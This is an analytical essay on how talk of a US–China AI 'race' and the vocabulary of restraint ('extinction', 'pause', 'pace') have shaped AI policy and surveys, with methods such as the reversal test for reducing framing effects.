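Researchers need a rule for recognizing a frame before they can count it. *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026) lists four criteria from the communication scholars Cappella and Jamieson. A frame must have identifiable ideas and wording, appear regularly in journalism, be easy to tell apart from other frames, and be recognizable to people other than the researcher. The last criterion is especially important here because a researcher looking for race framing can find it in almost any sentence about the US and China.

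The researcher then applies the rule to many texts. People can do this by hand, which is slow, or a computer can search for keywords, which is fast but ignores meaning. Researchers can also train software on hand-coded examples or ask a large language model to do the coding. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with the older methods. Any of these methods can miss texts that use a frame or count texts that don't.

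For CSET's *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million English-language news articles from 325 American sources and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They used keywords to identify four frames, at least one of which appeared in 3,207 articles. The Competition frame covered any description of AI development as a race between companies or countries, and they identified it by looking for a mention of AI within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race", "battle", "rivalry" or "Sputnik".

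| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World Without Work (AI replaces human labour) | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic Gold Rush (AI creates enormous wealth) | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer Robots (weapons choose their own targets) | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

As a share of articles that mentioned AI, the Competition frame peaked in 2015, then fell and levelled off. About 43% of its uses date from 2020, but this doesn't show that race language was spreading fast, because by a rough calculation from the same figures, about 45% of all articles that mentioned AI are also from that year.

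The search probably missed many articles that used a frame. Imbrie and colleagues read 250 articles to check for missed frames and found "only six" that arguably used one. That is 2.4%, and 2.4% of the roughly 122,000 articles without a detected frame is about 2,900, nearly as many as the search found. Because the sample is so small, the true number could be between about 1,100 and 6,300. If 2,900 is right, the finding that more than 95% of AI articles used none of the four frames still holds, but only barely. The ranking of the frames is less certain, because the search may have missed some frames more often than others.

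It also counted articles that have little to do with rivalry between nations. The Competition frame covers business rivalry too, and Google is the organization mentioned most often in articles with that frame. Three press release services accounted for about 30% of the frame's uses. The search terms could also have matched an announcement of an AI competition for students, or an article arguing that there is no AI arms race.

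The search is even less useful for studying the language of restraint. "Existential risk" was one of the search terms for Killer Robots, so the counts don't separate warnings about extinction from campaigns against autonomous weapons. The database also lacks The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post, and the articles stop almost two years before ChatGPT's release.

Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, studied far fewer words but paid more attention to their meaning. He collected 300,000 words about AI from the EU, the UK and the US, many of them from committee hearings, and sorted the metaphors into 22 "narrative frames". Company representatives consistently used metaphors of a race, and civil servants consistently used metaphors of a journey. Advocates and academics often used metaphors of war, mixed with many others.

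One of Stone's examples of race language comes from Amodei, who told a US Senate committee that companies "race to be the first" and called for testing at "regular checkpoints". Stone points out that the rules of a race keep the competition fair but don't address whether to hold it. A call for safety rules can therefore still reinforce the idea of a race.

His broader findings are harder to assess because he gives no counts for the frames and no measure of how often two coders would agree. He also divides speakers into seven groups, so a few talkative witnesses could determine the result. If he had sampled the groups equally, each would have about 14,000 words, or an hour and a half of speech, from each of the three jurisdictions.

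Stone also claims that advocates unintentionally drive the public towards the industry's view by using the language of war without naming a convincing enemy. The public, he argues, then settles on a foreign state as the enemy and wants its own country's companies to win. He doesn't test this, and race isn't among the four frames he lists as particularly common in the public's comments. As evidence that metaphors in general are powerful, he cites a Stanford experiment in which people who read about crime as a beast favoured more policing than people who read about it as a virus. Gerard Steen and colleagues found no such effect in four follow-up experiments published in 2014.

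### How the race frame entered US policy

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates the American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council announced the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

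The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a 15-member body chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, gave this language official standing in 2021. In the *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, its leaders wrote that America "is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". *Chapter 14* of its final report, on protecting technology, is in a part called "Winning the Technology Competition". According to Transformer, the commissioners wanted five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

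But they also wrote that the US could compete with China "without ending collaborative AI research and severing all technology commerce", according to the South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*. The competition frame allowed for limited cooperation, even in a document about winning.

The Biden administration adopted a more ambitious goal in 2022. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, named computing, including AI, as one of three families of technology that would matter most over the next decade. The US had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, but he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible", according to CSIS's *Seismic Shift*. Under the new goal, any narrowing of the gap counts as a loss, even if the US stays a couple of generations ahead. On 7 October 2022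 the administration announced broad restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

Companies and investors used the same frame to oppose regulation at home. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. On a campaign website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, opponents warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

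The race frame then became central to federal policy. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring that the US is in a race for global dominance in AI. It calls for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and more government purchases of AI, and it discourages states from regulating AI. In its comments to the officials preparing the plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in every policy proposal, including a request for looser copyright restrictions on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that Google wrote of a "global AI competition" whose outcome would depend on policy decisions.

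### One goal, two chip policies

Biden and Trump both wanted to beat China, but they reached nearly opposite conclusions about chips. Biden's officials tried to keep advanced chips out of China. Under Trump, the US has repeatedly loosened the controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the new priority as exporting worldwide the "American AI technology stack", which includes chips, data storage and AI models. Trump's adviser David Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's.

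Talk of "winning" the AI race can support either limiting chip sales abroad or expanding them. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes military victory from economic victory. An official preparing for a war fought with AI has good reason to keep the best chips from an enemy, while one who wants to dominate the market has good reason to sell as many as possible, so that foreign developers come to depend on them.

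Both administrations used the race frame, so it can't explain the difference between these policies. A change in beliefs about AI explains more of it. Some of Biden's officials thought that AGI might arrive soon and give the first country to build it a permanent advantage, while Trump's adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". The two administrations also had different allies. Anthropic favoured strict controls, and Nvidia, which wanted to sell the chips, called the controls "misguided".

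The race frame may still have limited the options that officials considered. Restricting exports and promoting them are both ways of gaining an advantage over China, and neither is a joint slowdown. But the frame can't have ruled out cooperation entirely, since the president who promised to win the race also agreed to talks with China about AI in September 2026.

### Is the US in a race it must win?

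The case for racing usually rests on four claims: China is trying to build the most powerful AI first, whoever does so will gain a lasting advantage, safety rules would make the US lose its lead, and falling behind would be worse than the danger of going fast.

The evidence on Chinese aims is mixed. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on using AI throughout the economy. In its 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a large state project to build AGI would require. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it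 were trying to beat the US to superintelligence.

Believers in a race can point out that the heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a path to superintelligence. A government also doesn't have to announce its most ambitious military projects.

The US spends much more on AI than China. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to *Tom's Hardware*. In early 2025 Alibaba promised about $53 billion over three years. These figures cover more than AGI research, but they make it hard to believe that Chinese companies are spending as much as American ones. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sells to the Pentagon, nevertheless told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the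 US. He may have meant government spending, which is harder to check, but his claim would be very misleading about total investment.

Lower spending doesn't prove that China lacks ambition, though. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that spreading AI through the economy suits China's advantages. Chinese companies also have fewer advanced chips, partly because of American controls. The present evidence would look much the same if only a lack of chips kept them from racing, and in that case selling them more could change their behaviour. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says they are racing in other areas, such as efficiency and adoption. So "race" may fairly describe the competition for customers but not the competition for superintelligence.

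Abiri disputes that a lead would last. He notes that the gap in performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and argues that a lead that disappears so quickly isn't worth giving up safety rules for. A supporter of racing can use the same figures to argue that the US has no time to spare. They might also expect superintelligence to be different, because it could speed up its own development and turn a short lead into a long one. The past gap between ordinary models isn't enough to tell whether that would happen.

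Abiri argues that clear rules often help innovation, and compares AI with the car industry, which survived environmental standards. He cites a review that found environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that any safety rule would give China the lead, but it doesn't answer the objection to a deliberate slowdown, since the purpose of that policy is to go slower. A slowdown would need China's participation, a large enough existing lead or effective chip controls to prevent China from pulling ahead, as supporters of racing fear it would.

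The claim that losing the race would be worse than the danger of moving fast is partly a value judgment. The investor Marc Andreessen has called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a US lead also makes AI safer, because the US could give up part of it to do safety work at the critical moment and could negotiate with China from a position of strength.

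Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes both that China would not start a war to prevent American dominance and that the US government would use its lead to work on safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so. Their objections are strong, but Aschenbrenner is right that a government with no lead has less room to slow down alone, which is a real difficulty for people who want restraint.

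### Could talk of a race start one?

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that even without a real race, talk of one could encourage developers to neglect safety and make countries less willing to cooperate. They accepted that some of the competition was real. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, and Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

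Race language could be self-fulfilling. If American officials keep saying that they intend to dominate AI, Chinese officials may conclude that the US will not hold back and decide that holding back themselves would be too risky. American officials would then see China speeding up and feel that they had been right. In the stag hunt, this happens when each side becomes too doubtful of the other's restraint for its own to be worthwhile.

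The best direct evidence is an anecdote from Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, who was at a conference in Shanghai when the US released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. This supports the first step of the argument, since American wording apparently weakened the case for restraint in China, but it doesn't show that Chinese policy changed.

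The effects of American words and American actions are also hard to separate. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which the US restricts China's access to technology and China looks for ways to put pressure on the US. Losing access to chips would give China a reason to respond, whatever the US called its policy. CSET's *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* says the rhetoric often overstates what the technology can do, but attributes the growing zero-sum view of AI in both countries to political tensions.

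The criticisms that race language is false and that it is self-fulfilling are in some tension. American politicians and executives have described a race with China since 2017. If China still isn't racing to superintelligence nine years later, as the critics maintain, that supports the first criticism but weakens the second. Race language could still have had more effect on the US, or it may become more dangerous as AGI comes to seem achievable.

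Much of the criticism also comes from the same people. The Transformer article draws much of its content from a paper its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, and Rendall and colleagues cite both that paper and Ó hÉigeartaigh's own work. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be.

### "Extinction", "pause" and "pace"

People who want restraint also choose words and numbers that favour their case. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement describes how bad the outcome could be but not how likely it is, so someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1% and someone who thinks it is 50% could both sign it. Pandemics and nuclear weapons have already killed many people, so the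 comparison may make the risk from AI seem more credible to readers.

Rendall and colleagues are careful about American claims regarding China but less careful about forecasts. Their introduction cites the 2023 survey's forecast for all tasks but not its much later one for all occupations. They also compare people facing superintelligence to gorillas facing humans, and quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with ants in the path of a hydroelectric project. These analogies explain how a much more intelligent being could do harm without malice. But the analogies also assume that superintelligence would have goals that conflict with ours, which is a large part of what sceptics dispute.

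"Pause" makes restraint sound temporary and easily reversible, even when the proposal could amount to an indefinite ban. The 2023 open letter that popularized the word called for a pause of at least six months, but a pause that lasts until developers can prove their systems safe might never end. The word can also hurt supporters of a milder policy, since opponents can treat any request for more time as a demand to stop.

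By 2026 many insiders preferred the word "pace", which appeared in both the employees' letter of July 2026 and Amodei's September essay. It describes Amodei's proposal accurately, because he wants development to continue. But the word is vague, since it covers slowing progress by 5% as well as by 80%. Two people could endorse it and still disagree about nearly everything a government would have to decide.

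The word "pace" also keeps the metaphor of the race. Runners pace themselves to do well, and Amodei wants to slow down without letting China overtake the US. If Stone is right that race language treats the race as inevitable, politicians may accept "pace" more easily than "pause" because it challenges less of what they already believe. This is an inference, since no experiment has compared support for the same policy under the two names.

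Trump's vocabulary makes restraint sound harmful. In late September 2026 he said that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI, as CBS News and the Associated Press reported. "Stifle" implies that regulation would suffocate AI. "Brakes" is less one-sided than he may have intended, since most people want a fast car to have them. Neither word identifies a particular rule or its drawbacks. Zuckerberg's preferred phrase, in an August 2026 essay quoted by Rendall and colleagues, was "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which allows for a slowdown, but only for rivals.

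Critics also say that talk of catastrophe serves the companies. A warning that a product could end the world also advertises its power, and a rich company may find it easier to meet strict rules than a small competitor would. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic does have something to gain from its positions. For example, the chip controls that Amodei supports hold back its Chinese rivals.

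But a lot of industry money has gone to the other side. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda", and Meta set up two funds of its own. If warnings of catastrophe were mainly a way for big companies to get favourable rules, more of them would presumably be spending money to get those rules. Race language is at least as useful to these companies. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the idea of a US–China arms race a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it wins them government support.

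Readers have reason to check the claims of both camps but not to dismiss them, because motives don't show whether either danger is real. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in companies that would benefit from the expansion he recommended. He may have designed his argument to attract investors, or he may have invested because he believed it. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has supported work on catastrophic risks from AI and two of the think tanks that, according to the article, shaped Biden's policy.

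### An accord and a dialogue with two names

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* and other news reports describe commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding".

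Both parts of the name overstate these commitments. "Accord" suggests an agreement between parties that can hold one another to it, and "super intelligence" suggests limits on the most dangerous future systems. Board committees and auditors are ordinary tools of corporate oversight, and a company could have both while developing AI as fast as possible. They could still be useful, for example if an auditor found that a company was ignoring its own safety rules. The episode also shows that Trump's slogans are a poor guide to his policy, since he signed the accord on the same day that he promised never to "stifle" AI.

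A few days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The US said both sides had agreed to the term, while Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of it, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* and a Reuters report. The Chinese statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

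The two names could point to different agendas. Talks about superintelligence would cover loss of control and the speed of development, whereas talks about AI could just as easily cover chip exports, technical standards or trade. The Chinese name also fits the Chinese government's habit of treating AI as a general-purpose technology. But governments often describe the same meeting differently to satisfy audiences at home, and using two names may have made it easier for both to agree. The topics officials discuss will be better evidence of their agendas than either name.

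### Did the words change any decisions?

The clearest example of race language justifying a decision already made comes from January 2025. Trump had promised to undo Biden's AI safety rules, and he revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office. DeepSeek released r1 the same day. Sacks then said that r1 showed the race was very competitive and that Trump "was right to rescind" the order, but r1 can't have been the reason for a step Trump had promised before its release.

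Sullivan's phrase about the largest possible lead also came too late to have caused the chip controls. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* dates the first disclosure of new restrictions on Nvidia and AMD to 1 September 2022. Rhodium Group's *Running Target* cites a Reuters report from 11 September that the government planned to formalize wider rules. Sullivan gave his speech on 16 September.

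The 2021 commission may have had more influence. Its members recommended controls on chipmaking equipment before the government adopted them, and WIRED traced the key work on the controls to people including Jason Matheny, who had worked for the commission. But besides a way of talking about China, the commission supplied policy proposals, contacts and trained staff. Advanced chips also have military uses, which would have given officials a reason to restrict them even without any talk of a race.

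Race language did not obviously decide the fate of SB 1047 either. The California legislature passed the bill despite the warnings about China, and Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it. In his veto message, he objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of the risks of their use, though the campaign may have influenced him in ways he didn't mention.

The race frame does not always succeed. Samm Sacks called it "an open secret" in Washington that people can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it. But in 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that the US would lose the AI arms race without it. The House passed the ban, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

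Trump's postponement of an AI executive order in May 2026 is the best candidate for a decision that race language did change. Banks and other institutions had become worried about how well models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could find weaknesses in software, and a push for the government to vet the most powerful models followed. Trump called off the signing a few hours before the ceremony. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

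This is better evidence than the earlier cases because he gave the reason at the time of the decision, and the decision went against his own administration's plan. But there are other explanations. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites people who said several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that the change followed calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders, and PYMNTS also mentions objections from prominent industry figures.

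If the callers persuaded Trump by warning that the order would make the US lose its lead over China, the race frame helped change his mind. If he changed it because powerful allies objected, he may have cited the lead only because it was the most respectable reason to give. A record of the calls would help distinguish these explanations, but might not show which argument mattered to him.

Whatever the cause, the effect on policy was small. Trump signed an order 12 days later, on 2 June. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the earlier draft "nearly identical", and O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, describes it as similar. Mitchell calls the final version scaled back. These descriptions are compatible, because the new order kept the review voluntary but cut the government's time to examine a model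 from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. If the fear of losing a lead caused that change, its effect was to shorten a review that companies could already decline.

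## Methods for reducing framing effects

Several methods can make a decision depend less on how someone first described the issue. One is to ask for the opposite case. For example, before Trump postponed his executive order in May 2026, he could have asked an adviser to argue that signing it would protect America's lead. Other methods change the question, how a person thinks about it, what an argument has to justify, or who takes part in the discussion. Researchers have tested many of these methods, though mostly on subjects other than AI.

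### Changing the question

A split-sample test measures a framing effect without removing it, but if the pollster publishes both results, readers can see how much the answer depends on the wording.

Randomized message testing is as useful for moving opinion as it is for finding neutral wording. In three surveys described in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute, which develops communication strategies for social issues, tested messages about bias in AI on 7,867 US adults. It assigned the messages at random, made people spend at least 30 seconds on them and shuffled the order of the questions that followed. A pollster looking for neutral wording could copy all of these steps. However, the institute's control group read no message, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a message's wording from the effect of its facts.

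Chance can mislead either kind of researcher. With the institute's 5% threshold for significance, about one in 20 comparisons of messages that had no effect would seem to show one. A small sample can also easily miss a real effect, which could mislead a pollster who hopes to find no difference.

Once a pollster has two different answers, it is tempting to average them. Suppose people would give the answer T under perfectly neutral wording, and the two wordings shift it by b₁ and b₂. If the first wording has weight w, the average is

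w(T + b₁) + (1 − w)(T + b₂) = T + w·b₁ + (1 − w)·b₂

Averaging the answers to two wordings of a question removes the framing bias only if the wordings push answers in opposite directions and the weights happen to be right. If the neutral answer is 10% and the wordings produce 18% and 8%, an equal average gives 13%. Weights of one-fifth and four-fifths would give 10%, but nobody could know to choose them without already knowing the neutral answer. If both wordings push the answer above 10%, no weighted average of the two can equal 10%. People without a settled opinion may not have a neutral answer at all.

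Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled AI Impacts' 2023 forecasts for the automation of all tasks and all occupations. The combined forecast gives a 50% chance of automation by 2073, compared with 2047 for tasks and 2110 for occupations in his table (Grace and colleagues published 2116 for occupations). He argues that publishing the two results separately left room for selective interpretation, and he found that people had reported the earlier date far more widely. This is a good reason to report a single figure, but it doesn't make 2073 more accurate than the other dates. The figure also depends on his choice of the median of the respondents' forecasts instead of the mean. He has "moderate" confidence that combining the questions is an improvement, and "very low" confidence in using the median.

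The weights can matter as much as the decision to pool. A simple average of the published dates, which is cruder than his method, gives about 2081 if tasks and occupations count equally, but 2068 if each respondent counts equally, because more than twice as many people answered about tasks.

The type of average can matter even more. The general public's two median estimates of extinction risk, 5% and 1 in 15 million, have an ordinary average of 2.5%. Some forecasters prefer to multiply the odds together and take the square root, which gives about 1 in 17,000. The first result is more than 400 times the second. Pollsters who pool answers should therefore choose the weights and the type of average before seeing the results, and publish the separate answers too. Adamczewski also recommends showing how much experts disagree, which a single date does not show. For automation by 2048, the middle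 half of the experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

A simpler remedy is to balance the options, but mentioning both sides is not enough. In wording experiments in the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that adding a phrase like "or oppose" to a question barely changed the answers, while adding a specific counterargument often did. The result therefore depends on which counterargument the pollster picks. A question can give a reason for each side and still be biased, as in "Some people think a slowdown would save humanity, while others think it would have drawbacks." Asking supporters and opponents of a slowdown to write their own side's reason would help, provided the two reasons are about equally long and concrete.

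A survey can show odds beside small percentages. When a respondent types 1%, it could add "1 in 100" and let them revise the figure. If the survey also lists events for comparison, it should include common ones as well as rare ones. The best evidence that number formats can help comes from medicine. In a 1998 study by Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer, physicians estimated the chance that a patient with a positive test had the disease. They were right 10% of the time when the information came as probabilities and 46% of the time when it came as counts of people. But those problems had correct answers, while there is no agreed answer for the chance of extinction from AI.

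Better estimates of AI risk won't help if people are answering different questions. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possible stars on three others. People could reasonably say 1/6 if asked how confident they are that a star will come up, since only one star is certain, and 4/6 if asked whether a star could come up. The gap between the answers measures ignorance about the die, which CSET argues is also the main kind of uncertainty in AI risk. A survey could therefore ask how strongly the evidence shows that AI will cause a catastrophe, and separately how much of the evidence leaves the possibility open. Answers of 5% and 60% would be consistent, though an official may find such a wide range hard to act on.

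Questions about a slowdown should also specify who else slows down, by how much, and how anyone would know. AI Impacts' assumption that any change affects all projects equally covers the first two. However, respondents may ignore such a condition. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents ignored an instruction to consider what was feasible instead of what people would adopt.

Adding detail to a question can also bias the answers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts to imagine that governments and organizations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce AI risks. They kept the description short because a specific detail, such as a percentage of GDP, might have anchored the answers. They accept that different experts may have imagined different policies as a result. Specific details are usually better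 when the question is about an actual agreement, since the numbers in the agreement are part of what people have to judge.

### Changing how a person thinks about it

In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked supporters and opponents of the death penalty to evaluate studies of whether it deters murder. Telling participants to be unbiased had little effect. Bias fell much more when they were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged the same study the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion.

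"Consider the opposite" also reduces anchoring. In 2000, Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues asked car experts to value a used car after mentioning a price of either 2,800 or 5,000 German marks. Some of the experts were first asked to say what was wrong with the price they had heard, which cut the gap between the high and low groups' valuations by more than half. Someone who has just read that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction could likewise give one reason why 10% is too high and one why it is too low before making an estimate.

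Asking for too many reasons can backfire. In 2002, Lawrence Sanna and colleagues found that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the actual outcome had been likely. They apparently took the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that there weren't many. Two or three reasons are probably enough.

Asking people only to justify their own choice has had mixed results. In a 1994 experiment by Kazuhisa Takemura, the framing effect disappeared among people who had extra time and had to justify their answers. Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir found in 2003 that the effect persisted when people were asked for reasons. One possible explanation is that people look for reasons within the frame they were given. A person who reads that a treaty "gives up eight months" can write a thoughtful paragraph on the value of eight months without considering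 the four months that remain.

Restating the problem adds the half of the description that the original wording left out. The person rewrites "gives up eight months" as "keeps four", or writes out both, and then answers again. DeKay's complete descriptions reduced the framing effect by nearly 60%, but some framing effect remained in McKenzie and colleagues' experiment even though everyone read both versions.

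Giving consistent answers to two versions of a question doesn't show that the framing had no influence. LeBoeuf and Shafir found that people who enjoy thinking were as susceptible as others to the first version they saw, but more consistent when they later saw the second. They may have remembered their first answer and stuck to it. If so, the first wording influenced both answers, and the consistency made their view look firmer than it was. Half the participants should therefore start with each version.

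Restating is also harder with emphasis frames, because "race" has no exact opposite. The closest equivalent is to replace the label with the facts it stood for, such as who is ahead, by how much, and what the leader would gain.

### The reversal test

People can remain biased towards the status quo even when they think carefully. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, propose a check for this bias and apply it to human intelligence. Many people think that safely raising intelligence would have bad consequences overall, and most of them would presumably say the same about lowering it. Anyone who holds both views must believe that the present level is a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse. Only a few possible levels can be local optima, and it would be a coincidence if we were at one of them. Bostrom and Ord therefore put the burden of proof on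 people who oppose both changes. If they can't give a good reason, status quo bias becomes a plausible explanation for their view.

Bostrom and Ord's "The Reversal Test" doesn't discuss the pace of AI, but the test is easy to apply to it. Someone who opposes making AI progress 20% slower and also opposes making it 20% faster must explain why the present pace is near the best. More than a quarter of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey held this position. Today's pace depends on company budgets, the supply of chips and the number of good engineers, and it would be lucky if these had combined to produce the best speed for humanity.

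One reply is that competition already sets a good pace for AI development, because companies that go too fast release bad products and companies that go too slowly lose customers. Bostrom and Ord consider a similar argument about evolution and intelligence. They answer that evolution favors traits that help reproduction, and these don't always make lives go well. Markets likewise reward profit, and a company suffers only part of the harm from a disaster that affects everyone.

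Transition costs are a better reply. The cost of switching might justify the US in not adopting the metric system, even if metric units are better. A slowdown would leave expensive data centres underused and require years of negotiation, while a sudden acceleration would strain electricity supplies. Bostrom and Ord point out that such costs occur only once, while the benefits of a better level are permanent. That answer is weaker for a slowdown that lasts only a year, although safety research done in that year could have lasting benefits.

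Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord propose a double reversal test to separate transition costs from bias. In an AI version, an earthquake closes a chip factory and threatens to slow AI progress by 20%. People taking the test first decide whether the government should subsidize other factories to maintain the present pace. Those who say yes then suppose that the first factory later reopens, so progress will become 20% faster than it is now unless the government shuts the extra factories. Someone who would keep them open has accepted a faster pace, and can't object to acceleration in general.

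The test also works in the other direction. In this version, a discovery threatens to speed up AI by 20%, and the government limits computing power to maintain the present pace. If the discovery later stops helping, someone who would keep the limit has accepted a slower pace than today's. The comparison is imperfect because AI would have changed in the meantime, and the best pace might have changed with it.

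A third reply is that if we don't know which direction is better, it may be prudent to leave things alone. Bostrom and Ord answer that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains. Keeping the pace of AI development constant also doesn't keep the world constant, because developers will continue to build systems that nobody has experience of controlling.

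The most serious reply is that an American official can oppose both slowing down and speeding up without any bias if the present pace is a Nash equilibrium, where neither the US nor China can gain by changing its own pace alone. But this reasoning only covers changes by one country. Both might gain by changing together, as in a prisoner's dilemma, so the official still has to explain why the present pace would be better than a joint slowdown. The official might answer that China would cheat, which inspectors could help to check.

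The reversal test is less useful for detecting status quo bias when the proposed changes are very large, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge. Someone who opposes both a complete ban and a tenfold acceleration is claiming only that the best pace lies somewhere in between, which would not be much of a coincidence. The test also can't detect a bias in favour of change, so wanting AI to go faster or slower doesn't show that someone is unbiased.

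### Competing frames and mixed groups

In 2004, Druckman tested two remedies that resemble ordinary political debate. He gave people framing problems on subjects such as disease and employment. Some also read the opposite description of the problem before answering, while others discussed it in small groups whose members had read either the same version or different ones. Framing effects largely disappeared among people who had read the opposite description or talked to people who had. The effects persisted more in groups whose members had all read the same version.

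Kertzer's groups may have been as biased as individuals partly because discussion can correct a frame only if someone in the group offers a different one. A committee of officials who have all spent years preparing to compete with China might discuss an AI slowdown at length without questioning the word "race".

Presenting both frames doesn't always prevent framing effects. Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in 2007 that when a strong frame competes with a weak one, the strong one tends to win, even if people hear the weak one more often. In 2010 they found that when people heard opposing messages days or weeks apart, most gave more weight to the latest. A fair hearing on an AI agreement would therefore need good advocates for both sides, speaking on the same day. If several panels heard them, the speaking order would need to be randomized. Listeners could still find one side more convincing,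 and should if its argument is better.

### What an expert panel inherits

The Delphi method is meant to provide the benefits of discussion without the social pressure. Experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, see a summary of the others' responses, and can revise their answers over several rounds. Saeri and colleagues used it with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and organizations took no additional measures.

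The experts could change their ratings but not the list of 24 risks, which came from an earlier review that had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. One risk was "competitive dynamics", defined as competition in an AI "race" that increases the risk of developers releasing unsafe systems. This definition assumed that competition is a race and makes AI less safe. An expert who thinks competition mostly makes products more reliable could say so in a comment, but still had to rate the risk as defined. The panel gave it an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest in the study, and a 16.6% chance of catastrophe. The three rounds of revision did not test how the experts would have rated the risk under a neutral definition.

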